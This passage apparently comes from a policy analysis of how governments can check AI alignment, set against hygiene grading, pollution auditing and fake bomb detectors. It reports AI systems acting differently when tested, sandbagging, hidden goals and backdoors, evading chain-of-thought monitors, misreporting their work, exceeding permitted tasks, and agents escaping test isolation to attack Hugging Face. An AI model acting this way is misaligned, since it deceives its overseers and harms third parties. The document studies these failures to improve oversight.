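Finally, the limit on the failure rate does not hold if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a misaligned system recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in all of those. Three million clean trials then count as only 300,000, and the limit rises from one failure in a million to one in 100,000. If the system recognises every test, the trials set no limit. The tester sees the same clean record in each case.

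### When a system recognises the test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 language models can tell tests from real use. Each model classified 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The models scored between 76 and 89 per cent. The newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

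These scores measure the ability to spot a test when asked, which a model may not use unprompted. There is some evidence that models do. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of some of its test runs. They also cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such awareness in 20 per cent of cases early in training and 80 per cent later. Models can also recognise a test without writing so, so these figures are lower limits.

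Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, spoils a test only if it changes the model's behaviour. Several groups have strengthened or suppressed the internal signals associated with this recognition and found that safety-relevant behaviour changed. A model may behave well because somebody is checking, which produces a false pass, or badly because it treats a simulation as having no consequences, which produces a false alarm.

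It is hard to measure how well models tell tests from real use. Li and colleagues found that models of every family rated sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model wrote a session accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in the ratings, enough to change the ranking of the models under test. Older comparisons between models are therefore doubtful, although the finding that models do much better than chance still holds after correcting for this effect.

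Testers can respond by making their tests more realistic. Anthropic did this in January 2026 with Petri, its automated auditing tool, according to its *Alignment Science Blog*. A government has an advantage over a laboratory here, because it can build tests of routine work from its records of how its own officials use AI.

### Audits for hidden goals

In an alignment audit, auditors search an AI system for hidden or unintended goals without waiting for it to fail. Researchers test whether such audits work by planting a goal in a system and challenging auditors to find it.

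Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a form of reward hacking (earning high scores in ways the trainers did not intend) and to conceal this objective. Three of four human teams found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

Four teams are too few to show which kind of access mattered, and people cannot play again once they know the answer, so Anthropic had AI agents play the same game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which analyse a network's internal activity. A single agent found the objective 13 per cent of the time, and often failed because it stuck to an early idea. Using a second layer of software to pool the findings of many agents raised the figure to 42 per cent.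 Four independent agents would have reached about that level if the software had identified every correct answer, so the agents probably tended to miss the same things.

Anthropic reports that using interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning the game. A customer who can only send messages to a model can do neither. But Anthropic developed its agents on the same game it used to score them, which may have inflated the results.

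Sheshadri and colleagues tested a much larger set of models and reached a different conclusion about interpretability. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalties or opposition to AI regulation, and trained the models not to confess. An AI auditor investigated each model and then made ten guesses. When the auditor could only chat with the model, one of the guesses was right 35.5 per cent of the time. With the best tool, which had a second AI model write many different opening texts for the target to continue, this rose to 58 per cent.

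The tools that read the models' internals did worse than the best tools that only sent text. They helped when a model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confession. They did little for models that had learned from examples, and with the harsher training they made the auditor slightly worse than it was with chat alone. This may explain why interpretability looked so useful in Anthropic's 2025 game, from which Sheshadri and colleagues adapted the document method. For the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

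Extra access sometimes made the auditor less successful because it used the access badly. One tool, which pushed the models towards honesty, led them to report faults they did not have. The auditor followed these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent.

Neither game included a model with nothing to find, and the auditors knew this. The AuditBench agent could still score when nine out of ten of its guesses were wrong. A state that audits a real system does not know whether there is anything to find, so it also needs to know how often its auditors report a problem in a system that has none.

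In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), researchers led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, gave auditors five models. Two were sandbagging, or doing worse on some capability tests than they could have. The other three were clean but had odd, harmless habits. After 160 hours of work with transcripts, prompts and readings of the models' internals, the auditors had caught one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accused all three clean models. In a second phase, they had 80 hours and could train the models further, and they classified two of the five correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected on average from coin tosses.

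The second phase's more useful result was that training on just one correct answer to a test question brought every sandbagging model up to its full ability. The same training sometimes improved clean models too, so it was a poor way to tell which models had been sandbagging. But a state may not need to know which ones were, because it could train every system this way before testing it and trust the results more. Taylor and colleagues recommend this as a short-term measure, but warn that planted sandbagging may be easier to remove than sandbagging that arises on its own. The method also requires somebody to know the right answer, which is easy for a chemistry question and much harder for a test of loyalty in a crisis.

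Auditors did best against models that made no effort to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's own work and mixed them with two benign versions. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits worked with an AI agent that had produced about 2,100 test conversations. He identified all five correctly in under two hours, and was more than 97 per cent confident in his verdict on each saboteur.

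The agent alone would have caught only one of the three. It had flagged the incriminating conversations with the other two, but lost the evidence when it averaged thousands of results into a summary. Anthropic's red-teaming agent, which found seven of ten planted behaviours in an earlier test, also relied on a person to read its output. A state that buys automated audits would still need skilled people to read the results, and would be unwise to accept a summary score.

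| Test | Flaw found | Clean models wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 hidden-objective game, human teams | 3 of 4 teams | none in the test |
| Same game, one AI agent | 13% of attempts | none in the test |
| Same game, many AI agents pooled | 42% of attempts | none in the test |
| AuditBench, chat only | 35.5% of attempts | none in the test |
| AuditBench, best tool | 58% of attempts | none in the test |
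| Sandbagging game, first phase | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 |
| Overt saboteurs, researcher with AI agent | 3 of 3 models | 0 of 2 |

The small games are weak evidence of how well auditors catch flawed models or clear clean ones. An auditor who catches only 37 per cent of flawed models would still catch three out of three about one time in 20. An auditor who wrongly accuses 78 per cent of clean models would clear two out of two about as often. Taylor and colleagues say their sample is too small to estimate detection rates.

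AuditBench is large enough for a rough calculation. If half of all systems are aligned and auditors wrongly accuse one aligned system in ten, a system that passes an audit with the best AuditBench tool is 68 per cent likely to be aligned. If the flaws are as hard to find as those in the hardest group, the figure is 54 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent likelihood without an audit. A state with no close rival might find the first audit worth paying for, but a state in a close race would need an audit that passes far fewer misaligned systems.

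All these figures come from planted flaws, because a false-pass rate can only be measured when somebody knows the right answer. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, because they come from brief extra training, which tends to leave traces in a small part of the network, and because the AuditBench models are weaker than the systems a state would buy today. But they may also be harder to find, because their makers try to conceal them. No human would be hiding a goal that arose by accident, though a capable system might hide it. Taylor and colleagues think a system that reasons about its own strategy could be easier to catch, or harder if it adapts to the auditors. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

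### A supplier that hides something on purpose

A state that buys a model from a foreign company also has to consider deliberate deception. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser and colleagues, shows that whoever trains a model can give it hidden behaviour that no practical amount of testing its answers would reveal. The proof assumes, as modern encryption does, that certain problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

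For some simple kinds of model, the hidden behaviour stays undetectable even if the buyer receives the complete model and its training data. This holds even if the buyer dictated the data and the training procedure.

These results concern what a dishonest trainer could do, mainly with models that sort inputs into categories. They do not show that anybody has done this to a large language model, or that goals which arise by accident are equally hard to find. Audits are more likely to find an accidental goal, because it was not designed to avoid detection. Still, no amount of testing can fully replace a state's trust in the people who trained the model.

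### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers and monitoring software check this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of bad intentions. It is the closest thing testers have to a record of a model's motives, but its value depends on the model continuing to write down the reasoning that matters.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released with the model on 3 September, gives reason to doubt that this will last. OpenAI judged Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could underperform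 on tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

Together, these findings make the improvement harder to interpret. Suppose the old model misbehaves in 10 of every 1,000 tasks and the monitors catch 80 per cent of cases, producing 8 flags. If a new model receives 4 flags on the same number of tasks, it may have misbehaved 5 times under equally good monitoring, or 10 times, as often as before, with the monitors catching only 40 per cent. If OpenAI's flags depend partly on the written reasoning, some of the improvement could be due to the monitors missing more misbehaviour.

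OpenAI stresses that the worrying findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that in its other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. The distinction is fair, since a model that can hide something may not be inclined to. However, a state wants monitoring because it is unsure what the model is inclined to do, and a monitor that works only on a cooperative model does not remove that doubt. OpenAI itself concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the model's reasoning.

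Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that, in simulations by the UK institute, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers. Skill may explain part of the difference, because a model that is better at hacking will complete more of the attacks it begins. Even so, a customer who had read only the seller's overview would have expected Astra to be less likely than Sol to carry out such attacks.

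### What OpenAI found before releasing GPT-6.1 Astra

In its own tests later the same month, OpenAI found a problem that buyers would probably have been slow to notice. On 28 September it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its Codex coding tool for complex work with little human supervision. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

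According to Mint, GPT-6.1 Astra had become less prone to "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised action. A ministry using the model would have seen more jobs finished, but would have learned what the model had done along the way mainly from its own unreliable reports. A buyer judging by experience might therefore have paid more for the worse-aligned model.

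Careful customers would eventually have caught some of this by comparing the model's reports with its logs. But the laboratory could run the same comparison over thousands of tasks before anyone relied on the model, and it could measure the results against the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. Astra was less than a month old when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, so a buyer would have learned little about the new model from a good record with the old one.

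The episode counts against the assumption that developers supply only the safety that somebody pays for. OpenAI gave up a launch over faults that few customers would have seen at first. However, it did so after a summer in which its models had broken out of test environments and attacked another company, when another visible failure would have been very damaging. It is hard to say how much of the decision came from conscience and how much from fear of exposure. Buyers also learn only about the models that a laboratory says it has held back, and they can't tell how many others went on sale after similar results. Even in this case, the public account gives little detail. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) notes that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original report did not identify.

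### What each kind of access lets a state check

With only the public interface, a state can check everyday obedience quite well, because common failures show up within a few hundred cheap trials. When it looks for hidden goals, it is in the same position as the AuditBench agent that had only chat. That agent missed nearly two thirds of the flaws, even though it knew there was one to find. The tools that did best in that test needed an interface that lets the tester make the model continue raw text or write the user's side of a conversation, but they did not need the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network). A customer could reasonably ask for such an interface in a contract, because it gives away much less than the weights would.

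With complete logs of a system's actions, officials could check its reports and catch the kind of fault that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. The system's written reasoning is less dependable. It may reveal a bad intention, but finding none in the text is weak evidence that none exists, and may be even weaker evidence with the next model.

A state that has a system's weights can run checks that no interface permits, and these help show whether test results can be trusted. The state's experts can suppress the signals associated with recognising a test and see whether the system's behaviour changes. They can also train the system on correct answers before measuring what it can do, which may remove sandbagging they never identified. Evidence is mixed on whether reading a network's internals will uncover a hidden goal, and the method worked worst on the models trained most thoroughly not to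 confess.

Training data and records are probably the most valuable addition for finding goals that arose by accident. Searching the data was one of the two things that let Anthropic's agents succeed, and the records show which warning signs the developers noticed but did not act on. Neither offers any assurance against a supplier determined to deceive.

A state that trains a system itself, with staff it trusts, removes most of that last danger. The system can still acquire an unintended goal, and the state's engineers would have to look for it with the same audits everyone else uses. They could plant flaws in copies of the system to measure how often the audits miss planted flaws, but they would still have to guess how often the audits miss accidental ones.

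## What happened when hidden quality became public

Audits of AI systems are not yet reliable enough to show how buyers would react to a trustworthy verdict on alignment. Other markets can give some idea, because governments have sometimes measured a quality that buyers could not see and then acted on the result or published it. In Los Angeles they measured the cleanliness of restaurant kitchens, and in the Indian state of Gujarat they measured pollution from factories. There was a less tidy case in AI in 2026, when several serious failures became public without anyone planning it.

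### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera film of dirty restaurant kitchens over three evenings. A month later the county voted to put hygiene grades in restaurant windows, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. County inspectors already visited each restaurant about twice a year, at random times. Now they also left a card marked A for a score of 90 or more, B for 80 to 89 or C for 70 to 79. A restaurant that scored below 70 got a card showing the score.

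A state has trouble judging an AI system's goals, much as a diner has trouble judging a restaurant's kitchen. The diner can taste the food, but if he falls ill two days later, he may blame the wrong meal.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched every inspection result from 1996 to 1998 to confidential sales tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Each restaurant received its first card at its next inspection, so the timing was random. This let Jin and Leslie compare revenue at restaurants that had cards with revenue at those still waiting.

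Restaurants' revenue did not change with their hygiene scores before the cards were introduced, but it did afterwards where the law required restaurants to display them.

| Grade on display | Change in revenue compared with before the cards |
|---|---|
| A | +5.7% |
| B | +0.7% |
| C | −1.0% |

The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so an A was worth nearly $15,000. This reward for quality, which disappears in a lemons market, appeared within a year. Diners already cared about clean kitchens, or were at least ready to, though their earlier spending hadn't shown it. A state that pays nothing extra for alignment today may likewise value it more than its budget suggests.

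Some cities in the county took months to adopt the rule, and until then restaurants there could choose whether to display their grade cards. In theory, display should not need to be compulsory. Customers should assume the worst of a restaurant that hides its grade, so every restaurant except the worst has a reason to show it. Hygiene scores rose almost as much in these cities as elsewhere, by 3.9 per cent against 5.3 per cent, but revenue there did not differ reliably between grades.

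Jin and Leslie suspect that diners did not know display was voluntary and took an empty window to mean that the inspector had not yet visited. A restaurant with a B could then hide its card and pass for an A. They warn against reading much into the similar scores, since owners may have been preparing for compulsory display. Still, the revenue result is a bad sign for voluntary publication by AI laboratories, which can keep quiet about a poor audit if their customers do not know it took place.

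### Did the kitchens get cleaner?

The average inspection score rose from about 75 in the first half of the period to about 90 at the end, but more than half of that rise probably came from changes in scoring rather than better hygiene. In July 1997 the county dropped a subjective element, which added about 8 points to the average restaurant's score, and a smaller change in March 1998 added about 2. Jin and Leslie attribute 4.4 points to compulsory cards.

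Even those points are suspect. Scores formed a smooth curve before the cards, but afterwards a large spike appeared at exactly 90, the lowest score that earned an A. Some restaurants may have cleaned just enough to reach it. Jin and Leslie think it more likely that inspectors overlooked a small violation when a restaurant would otherwise have fallen a point or two short.

Jin and Leslie therefore used hospital admissions, which inspectors could not have influenced. In 1998, admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3 per cent in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2 per cent in the rest of California. After also comparing these with admissions for other digestive illnesses, they estimated that compulsory grade cards cut food-related admissions by 20 per cent. They argued that diners' move to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole fall, so kitchens must have improved.

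Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after 2003. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited this illness estimate in 61 per cent of the adoption debates identified. New York City alone set aside $3.2 million for its scheme. Governments will evidently pay for inspection when they can cite a striking number.

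Ho and his two co-authors undermined Jin and Leslie's estimate. They extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009 and added reports of laboratory-confirmed illnesses. These data showed that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades arrived. Investigators traced it mainly to one large egg ranch. Cases peaked around 1994 and then fell for years across Southern California, while the north had seen no such rise. Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995, so they saw only the decline.

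Orange County, next to Los Angeles, had no restaurant grades. Its salmonella rate fell from 20.3 to 12.0 cases per 100,000 people in 1998, while the rate in Los Angeles fell from 20.0 to 16.1. Ho and colleagues also ran Jin and Leslie's calculation on the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced cards when Los Angeles did. They found much the same effect, even though those counties had not. When they compared Los Angeles with its southern neighbours instead of the whole state, the estimated benefit disappeared.

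Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles had still fallen relative to central and Northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not statistically significant, but suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene there too.

That explanation is hard to believe. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) point out that Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles and that the decline began four years before the cards. Inspectors also needed months to reach all of the county's roughly 20,000 restaurants, so any benefit should have appeared first and most strongly in Los Angeles, but illness fell just as fast elsewhere.

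Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, and say they have no evidence against those findings. The evidence that grades changed what diners did is still convincing, but the evidence that they changed the kitchens is weaker, because much of it now depends on scores from inspectors who had a motive to round scores up.

The dispute also shows how hard it is to learn whether disclosure reduces a rare harm. Los Angeles County has millions of residents but had only 309 to 431 hospital admissions a year for food-related illness. Ho and colleagues had planned to use such admissions to judge a randomised trial of restaurant grades in and around Seattle, but found the numbers so erratic that even a 20 per cent fall would be difficult to detect. A state that graded AI systems to prevent catastrophes would have far fewer events to count, so grades could improve for years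 without the state knowing whether the systems had become safer.

### Who pays the auditor

The inspectors in Los Angeles worked for the county. In Gujarat, large polluting plants had to hire an auditor every year. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, and both the plant and the regulator received the report. Financial auditing works much the same way in most countries.

The Gujarat High Court set up the scheme in 1996 with rules meant to keep audits honest. Audit teams needed suitable degrees and fresh certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and auditors caught filing inaccurate reports could lose their licence. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. For most plants, that was less than it cost an auditor to visit three times a year, take the required readings and have a laboratory analyse them. Some auditors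 apparently did not take all the readings they reported. The regulator knew the reports were unreliable and gave them little attention.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement for two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly chose half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions for the reform. The other half kept hiring auditors as before.

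Under the reform, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor that it could not replace. A central fund paid the auditor a fee set in advance, which covered the real cost of the work and a modest profit. Auditors knew that an independent technical agency would re-check a fifth of their readings, usually within a couple of weeks, by measuring the same pollutant at the same place without warning. In the second year, their pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks.

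Duflo and colleagues also ordered secret re-checks at some of the plants under the old system. There, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings wrongly showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract less attention than very low ones. Under the reform, the rate of false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully about the plants that had not hired them. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This is encouraging for a state with few competent AI auditors to choose from, but it also suggests that an auditor's good reputation is weak protection when the laboratory is paying.

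Six months after the last audit, Duflo and colleagues measured emissions at every plant and found that average pollution was modestly lower in the reformed group, by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most. Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties, including closure, for plants far above the limit, so they had the most to fear from an honest report.

The Gujarat reports went to an official who could shut the plant, not to customers. This makes Gujarat a closer parallel than Los Angeles to a government deciding whether to use an AI system. Better information changed the sellers' behaviour without any buyer paying a higher price, because the state already had a rule and the power to enforce it.

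The experiment cannot show which part of the reform mattered, since every plant in the reformed group got all of it. Linking pay to accuracy seems to have helped on its own, but that evidence comes from comparing the two years and is weaker than the randomised result. The arrangement resembles the withdrawable payments that Bova et al. recommend for AI auditors. Those payments work only if the state soon learns what an auditor missed, which took weeks in Gujarat.

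A state could easily assign AI auditors, pay them itself and fix the fee, but re-checking their work would be harder. A second technician who puts a probe into the same chimney can show that the first was wrong, whereas a second alignment audit may repeat the errors of the first. The best tool in the AuditBench tests missed 42 per cent of planted flaws, and another honest auditor using it would probably miss many of the same ones. Re-checks would still expose an auditor who skipped the tests.

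Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by the economist David Rahman, in which the person paying an inspector secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. They did not need to do this because pollution varies by itself. A state auditing AI probably would need to, which is another reason to give auditors some systems with planted flaws.

Better evidence did not make such reforms popular. Despite repeated scandals in accounting and credit rating, Duflo and colleagues knew of no earlier case in which a government had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. Three former heads of the US financial regulator argued for compulsory rotation of auditors, but Congress left it out when it rewrote its rules on company audits in 2002. After the Gujarat experiment, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*,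 the researchers kept pressing the findings on Indian agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency.

### The AI failures of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's computer systems. They were taking part in a test of their hacking ability and should have been isolated from one another and from the outside world. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI realised four days later that its own agents had probably done it.

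METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. In a separate incident, an AI agent opened files on an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

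Customers who had thought of disobedience as a theoretical risk now had a well-documented example. If they had been underpaying for alignment only because they could not see the danger, some should have reacted.

OpenAI's revenue at first suggested that they had not. In mid-August, The Business Times reported that the company's annualised revenue, usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve, had passed $40 billion. At the end of September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put it at nearly $70 billion, citing unnamed sources who said that sales to businesses had more than doubled since July. A rise of about three quarters in six weeks, right after the worst publicity in the company's history, would have been remarkable.

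The reported rise was largely due to accounting. On 8 October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) cut the figure to $50 billion. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026), the higher number came mainly from an attempt to make OpenAI comparable with Anthropic, which counts sales made through cloud companies such as Amazon, while OpenAI normally does not. If the August figure used OpenAI's normal method, the rise was closer to a quarter.

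Results for the whole quarter are a better guide, though they too come from unnamed people who saw what OpenAI told investors.

| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue | $6.7 billion | $10 billion | nearly 50% |
| Anthropic's revenue | $11.5 billion | about $17 billion | about 47% |

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's growth to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and agents that automate work for customers. The last is striking because agents were what had gone wrong. ChatGPT's paying customers rose slightly to about 100 million, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

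Growth then stopped. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualised revenue was the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and that quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below OpenAI's own projections. The article names no source. Someone could cite the stalled revenue in autumn as evidence that customers punish unsafe behaviour, or the summer growth as evidence that they do not.

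### Why revenue cannot show indifference

Neither reading is reliable, because nobody knows what OpenAI would have earned without the incidents. Demand for AI was booming, and if revenue would otherwise have grown by 60 per cent in the third quarter, the incidents cost OpenAI about $0.7 billion. In Los Angeles, Jin and Leslie could compare restaurants that had cards with restaurants that were still waiting for them, but every AI customer heard about Hugging Face in the same month, so there is no similar comparison group.

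Anthropic is a poor comparison because on 30 July it disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Customers who wanted to leave OpenAI over safety would have found a similar problem at the other leading American supplier. The two companies would therefore be expected to grow at similar rates whether customers were unhappy with both or with neither. Anthropic's growth did slow sharply, from more than 140 per cent in the previous quarter, but a company can't keep growing at that rate for long anyway.

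Many customers may not have reached a decision yet. A business that signed a year's contract in the spring had nothing to renew in August, and one that had built its software around OpenAI's models would need months to switch. Total revenue also doesn't reveal departures when new customers replace the old. Contract renewals, the terms buyers demand and the premiums insurers charge would be much better evidence than sales.

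Buyers who lose confidence in a product might still buy it, but only at a lower price. OpenAI did cut its prices, though its effort to win back ground from Anthropic was reason enough to do so. One of its October models, GPT-6.1 Terra, cost half as much as two others in its range and was meant for high-volume work such as processing invoices, where low prices matter most.

Customers who stayed may have judged that the incidents were not their problem, since Hugging Face bore the damage. In Tsoy's model, firms pay for safety because accidents raise their own costs, but this accident raised someone else's. A customer who uses ChatGPT to draft letters could read and understand every report on the break-in and reasonably change nothing. That would be a real refusal to pay for alignment, but it would be caused by an externality, which better evidence would not fix.

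Governments have more reason than these business customers to consider harm to third parties, because they are responsible for the hospitals, companies and health records that a rogue agent might attack. They also account for only part of OpenAI's revenue, so even a perfect analysis of that revenue would reveal little about how ministries had responded.

### What made information change conduct

The news about AI agents was more alarming than a letter in a restaurant window, yet the letter had a clearer effect on buyers.

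| | Hygiene cards | Reformed audits in Gujarat | AI incidents of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | One letter | Above or below a legal limit | Long technical reports |
| Comparable between sellers | Yes, one scale for all | Yes, one limit for each pollutant | No, only failures that somebody noticed |
| Independent of the seller | Yes, county inspectors | Yes, assigned and centrally paid | Partly, through the victim and outside investigators |
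| Tied to a decision | Yes, where to eat | Yes, whom to penalise | Rarely |

Presentation matters even when the facts stay the same. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, found that when Yelp began posting restaurants' hygiene scores, users' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 per cent relative to the others. Yelp then put a prominent alert on the pages of restaurants below the same cut-off for a low score, and intentions fell by a further 9 per cent. Restaurants that had received an alert were also less likely to receive another.

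A letter grade or an alert also avoids the problem in Zhang and colleagues' model, where a truthful certificate fails because few buyers understand it. Ministers who would never read an audit report could act on a grade. But a grade has a cut-off, and results tend to cluster there. Inspectors in Los Angeles reported scores of exactly 90, and auditors in Gujarat reported pollution just inside the limit. Both groups had a reason to help the seller meet the cut-off.

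Independence does not guarantee reliable grades either. In *Fudging the Nudge*, an earlier study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, Ho found serious flaws in how cities ran their schemes. New York's inspectors scored so differently from one another that the grades were unreliable. They were public employees checking things they could observe, such as cockroaches and fridge temperatures. AI auditors, who disagree about much more basic questions, would probably do worse.

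Sellers also learn what earns a good grade. In an article by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Leslie warned that health insurers might change their behaviour to get the best mark even where the criteria were wrong for their patients. The danger is greater with AI because a laboratory can train a system directly on whatever the grader measures, whereas a restaurant would have to hide its violations at every surprise inspection.

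A useful AI grade would therefore have to start with conduct that a second inspector can measure again. One candidate is how often a system's account of its own work matches the logs, which OpenAI's testing found to be a weakness of GPT-6.1 Astra. A government could test every supplier's system on the same tasks, publish the results on one scale and refuse to renew contracts with suppliers that score below a set level. Laboratories would then have a reason to improve the visible part of alignment, though inspectors would learn little from the grade about a goal the system had never had a chance to act on.

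## Past state purchases of equipment whose key quality was hidden

A grade for AI systems would help only if governments acted on it when buying them. Governments have bought other equipment without being able to see the quality that mattered most, and much has since become public about three cases. Iraq and Thailand bought bomb detectors that could not detect anything. More than 120 countries bought cipher machines from a company that American and West German intelligence agencies secretly owned. British telephone companies bought Chinese network equipment, which the British government then spent a decade inspecting.

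### Bomb detectors

The ADE 651 was a plastic handle with an antenna that would supposedly swing towards explosives. James McCormick, a British businessman, had copied it from a failed American golf ball detector, and the antenna was not connected to anything. In *R v James McCormick*, the sentencing judge, Hone (2013), found that McCormick had sold more than 7,000 of the devices for between $2,500 and $30,000 each, though they cost less than $50 to make. One invoice shows sales of over $38 million to Iraq in nearly three years. *Iraq Counts on Magic Wands to Stop ISIS* (Siegel, 2015) puts the Iraqi sales at $85 million, but the invoice is firmer evidence.

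Thailand bought a similar British device, the GT200. Its Central Forensic Science Institute paid 6.8 million baht for six of them between 2007 and 2009, according to Thai PBS World's *Seller of GT200 fake bomb detectors given another 9 years*.

Guards learned little from using the detectors because bombs were rare. If one car in 10,000 carries a bomb, a device that never reacts is right 9,999 times out of 10,000. When a bomb did get through, its route was often unclear, and Iraqi checkpoints had other detection equipment. Hone thought the ADE 651 had in all probability contributed to deaths, but accepted that nobody could prove it had caused any particular death.

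Users also fooled themselves, because a person holding a loose antenna moves it slightly without meaning to. Psychologists call this the ideomotor effect. According to Slashdot's *The Little Bomb-Detecting Device That Couldn't*, Dale Murray of Sandia Labs, an American weapons laboratory, thought the effect so persuasive that scientific evidence did little to sway anyone who wanted to believe in the device.

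A buyer could still have tested a detector in an afternoon by hiding explosives in one of several boxes and asking an operator to find them. Thailand's science ministry ran such a test in February 2010, and Reuters' *Government halts purchase of British-made bomb detector* (2010) reports that the GT200 found the right box 4 times out of 20. A detector that found the right box 60 per cent of the time would score 4 or fewer about once in 3,000 such tests. According to Prachatai English, neither the operators nor the people supervising them knew where the explosives were.

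Twenty trials were enough because the seller claimed that the device worked routinely, and the testers could create the rare event at will by hiding a real explosive. A government testing an AI system cannot create a war in the same way.

The Thai prime minister stopped further purchases, but Bangkok Post's *Government bombs out* reports that security forces went on using the devices, especially in the troubled far south. Some soldiers complained that relying on the readings endangered them, and the army defended the practice. Nation Thailand's *NSTDA explains its THB7.57m test fee for bogus GT-200 bomb detectors* (2022) reports that, more than ten years later, the army paid a state laboratory 7.57 million baht to confirm that 757 of its GT200s were useless. That was 10,000 baht per device, less than 1 per cent of what the forensic institute had paid for each of its six.

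Iraq did worse with the ADE 651 bomb detector. According to Musings on Iraq (2010), American officials repeatedly told the Iraqis that the detectors did not work. The Interior Ministry then produced a report clearing itself, and the minister stopped his own inspector general from investigating the purchase. Britain banned exports of the devices in 2010, and their seller, McCormick, received the maximum sentence of ten years in 2013. Iraqi police were still carrying them in 2015. According to Pike's *The ADE 651 bomb detector was one of the worst cases*, Iraq fully withdrew them only after a 2016 bombing in Baghdad's Karrada district killed hundreds of people.

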